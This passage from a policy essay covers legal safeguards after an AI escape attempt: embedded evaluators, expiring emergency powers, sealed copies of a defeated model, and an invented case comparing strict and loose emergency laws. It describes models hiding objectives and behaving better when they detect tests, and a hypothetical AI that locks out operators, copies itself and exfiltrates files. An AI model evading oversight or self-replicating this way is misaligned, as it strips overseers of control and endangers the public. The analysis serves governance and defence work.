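Limiting reviewers' access would help protect developers' legitimate trade secrets and details of how a system escaped, which could help someone repeat the attempt. But reviewers who can only ask an AI system questions may miss what it is hiding. Forethought cites an experiment in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. The team that could only query the model failed, while the teams that could see its training data succeeded. Behavioural tests can also mislead. In 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised many safety tests as tests and generally behaved unusually well when it did, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*.

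In September 2026, Amodei (2026) pledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that "we will do the same".

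Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by mid-October six METR employees had desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic says it cannot veto their findings on risks and incidents. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

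These arrangements would need several changes to work in an emergency. After an attempt, investigators might need customer data to learn whether the system had manipulated its users. They would also need more people. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Anthropic also chose METR itself, and a company under suspicion should not choose its own investigator. A law could let an independent body appoint the evaluators at the developers' expense. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation, so at least one developer might accept such a duty.

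The larger gap is that these evaluators work in companies. After a failed takeover, the people who most need supervision may be officials who have taken charge of a company's systems, so evaluators should have the same access to any government unit that runs advanced AI. Evaluators also can't stop anything themselves. *The Digital Gorilla* proposes independent review boards that can revoke permission for an emergency AI system. The two ideas would work better together, with evaluators giving evidence to a board that can act on it. Rozenshtein suggests a government inspector general for AI, with technical staff and clearance to see secret systems, but he warns that agencies often capture the inspectors meant to oversee them.

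Review is failing if redactions keep growing, or if the government replaces evaluators soon after they report something inconvenient. It is also unreliable if reviewers depend on AI tools from the developer under investigation, because those tools could have the same hidden flaw as the AI they are used to investigate.

### When each power lapses

Rozenshtein suggests that emergency declarations expire after 30 or 60 days unless renewed. Parliament can set an expiry date even though nobody can know in advance how long it will take to find every copy of a system, because the government can return with evidence if it needs more time. Different powers can also have different dates. Thirty days may be enough for limits on access, which could quickly give a few people an advantage, while inspections of data centres could run for 60.

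Rozenshtein acknowledges that a president can veto such limits, or interpret them narrowly once they are in force. Automatic expiry reduces the risk of narrow interpretation, because the power ends even if the president ignores a request to give it up. Rising majorities, as Ackerman proposed, and review by an outside body, which France added in 2008, would make renewal harder over time.

A legal power can expire while the software used under it keeps running. *The Digital Gorilla* recommends sunset clauses that automatically shut down emergency AI systems as well as ending the authority to use them. For instance, a monitoring program could need a new digital key from parliament every 60 days and stop working without it. Government engineers might still find a way round this, but they would have to break the law deliberately, whereas now they might just forget to turn the program off.

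Warning signs include a single vote to renew all the powers and a program that keeps collecting data after its legal basis has ended.

### What to destroy and what to return

Officials will have reasons to keep the defeated system, since it is evidence and engineers may need it to recognise another copy. Investigators may also make versions without safeguards to reproduce the attempt. Those versions would be extremely useful to anyone planning a takeover, because they would not refuse to help. Forethought suggests that developers create them only for particular tests and perhaps delete them after each one.

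However, a rule requiring the government to destroy everything would also destroy any evidence that it had exaggerated the danger or used the systems against its rivals. A better rule would require it to destroy dangerous models and any data about people who are not under suspicion, but to keep the logs of what officials did. One sealed copy of the defeated system could remain in storage, with a court, parliament and the evaluators each holding one of the three keys needed to open it.

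Deleting a model, unlike returning a building, is hard for the public to verify, because the file is easy to copy and a copy may remain. The government should therefore register every copy from the first day and have evaluators witness each deletion. An unregistered copy would be strong evidence that this system had failed, as would missing logs, particularly from the days when the president had the most power.

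### An invented case

The following case is invented. A country's parliament has 100 seats, and 55 members support the president. An AI system at a private company locks the operators out of a data centre and uses the computers there to run copies of itself. Engineers cut the power after nine hours, on day 0. Records show that the system had sent out large files, so there may be copies elsewhere. On day 50, outside evaluators report finding two inactive copies and no sign of a third.

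In the first version, a strict law ends emergency powers on day 7 unless 51 members approve them. Keeping them then takes 60 votes on day 60, 70 on day 120 and 80 on day 180. In the second version, a loose law keeps the powers in force until the president gives them up or parliament votes to end them. The president can veto parliament's decision, and overriding the veto takes 67 votes.

| After the decisions of | Day 7 | Day 60 | Day 120 | Day 180 |
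|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict law: people with access to the best systems | 120 | 600 | 5,000 | The public |
| Strict law: emergency powers in force | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Strict law: votes needed to keep them | 51 | 60 | 70 | None left to renew |
| Loose law: people with access | 100 | 40 | 12 | 12 |
| Loose law: emergency powers in force | 4 | 6 | 8 | 8, now permanent |
| Loose law: votes needed to end them | 67 | 67 | 67 | 67 |

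On day 7 the two countries look almost the same. Both governments are keeping the data centre closed, suspending the rogue model, limiting who may use other advanced systems and inspecting the 40 largest data centres. Under the strict law, 91 members of parliament vote to approve these measures. The only other difference is that the strict law also gives access to the advanced systems to 20 people chosen by parliament's parties, including the opposition, which brings the total to 120.

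By day 60 both presidents have read the evaluators' report. Under the strict law, the government asks to keep only the inspections and the limits on hacking tools, and wins 72 votes. The owner gets the data centre back, and a court orders every copy of the rogue model destroyed except a sealed one. Under the loose law, the president classifies the report and ends the evaluators' access. His staff start using the closed data centre, and he dismisses 300 officials by list, claiming they had worked with the rogue system.

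The second version becomes a power grab on day 60. Until then, each of the president's measures could have hindered the AI system, but running the data centre for his own staff does nothing to stop it. He has also removed the people who could tell parliament this. He has broken no law, so this is executive aggrandizement rather than a self-coup. Parliament could still stop him if 22 of his supporters joined the 45 other members.

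On day 120 the government under the strict law asks for another 60 days. It gets 66 votes, four too few, and its last two powers lapse. Under the loose law, the president begins monitoring every customer of every cloud company. He also makes the army and the ministries adopt a single AI system that takes its final instructions from his office. Even 67 votes might not be enough after that, because the system does the work of many officials who would otherwise have carried out parliament's decision. By day 180 his 55 supporters have written all eight powers into ordinary law.

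The case is simplified, since the second president misuses almost every opportunity and the first misuses none. But the second president could have done all this without planning it on day 7. Forethought argues that many leaders would try to seize power only if an easy opportunity came up, so safeguards could prevent most attempts even if a determined leader could remove them. This is plausible, though nobody has been able to test it with advanced AI.

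### If a hidden system outlasts the law

Suppose that under the strict law a third copy did exist, and it attacks on day 135. Inspectors might have found it if four more members had voted on day 120 to continue inspections. The danger could also be much larger than one copy. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Such a swarm might not need a large data centre, in which case inspectors would be looking in the wrong place.

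The government could still respond after the powers expire, because a new attack would let the president act alone for another seven days. To stop him from renewing the emergency with an old claim, the panel should have to certify new evidence before parliament could approve a new emergency. The drawback is that a hidden AI system would have some time to prepare unnoticed, and the first evidence may be the damage it does.

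Permanent laws could fill part of this gap. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that in June 2026 Amodei proposed letting a government agency block or withdraw dangerous AI models, much as aviation regulators can ground unsafe aircraft. Such an agency could continue routine inspections after an emergency, and its decisions could be appealed in the ordinary way to the courts. But its powers would never expire, so a president who controlled it might not need an emergency to use them. Parliament should keep those powers narrow and give the agency no right to use the models it withdraws.

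A claim that a hidden copy may exist also becomes weaker with time if the search is effective. Suppose investigators think there is a 20 per cent chance of another copy, and each month of searching has a 50 per cent chance of finding it if it exists. After two months without finding one, the chance falls to about 6 per cent, and after four months to about 1.5 per cent. If each month of searching has only a 10 per cent chance of finding an existing copy, the chance that one exists is still about 14 per cent after four months. But a fifth month of that search has only a 1.4 per cent chance of finding anything. The case for renewing the same search therefore declines either way, and a government that is still worried should ask for a better method.

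This reasoning applies less well to limits on access, which may protect people from a hidden system even if nobody ever finds it. If the possible damage is great enough, a 1.5 per cent chance may still be too high. A legislature that sets fixed time limits accepts that risk to reduce the danger from the people who hold the emergency powers. If it thinks the risk is too great, it could set a longer first period for inspections, which give officials less power than confiscated computers or exclusive access would.
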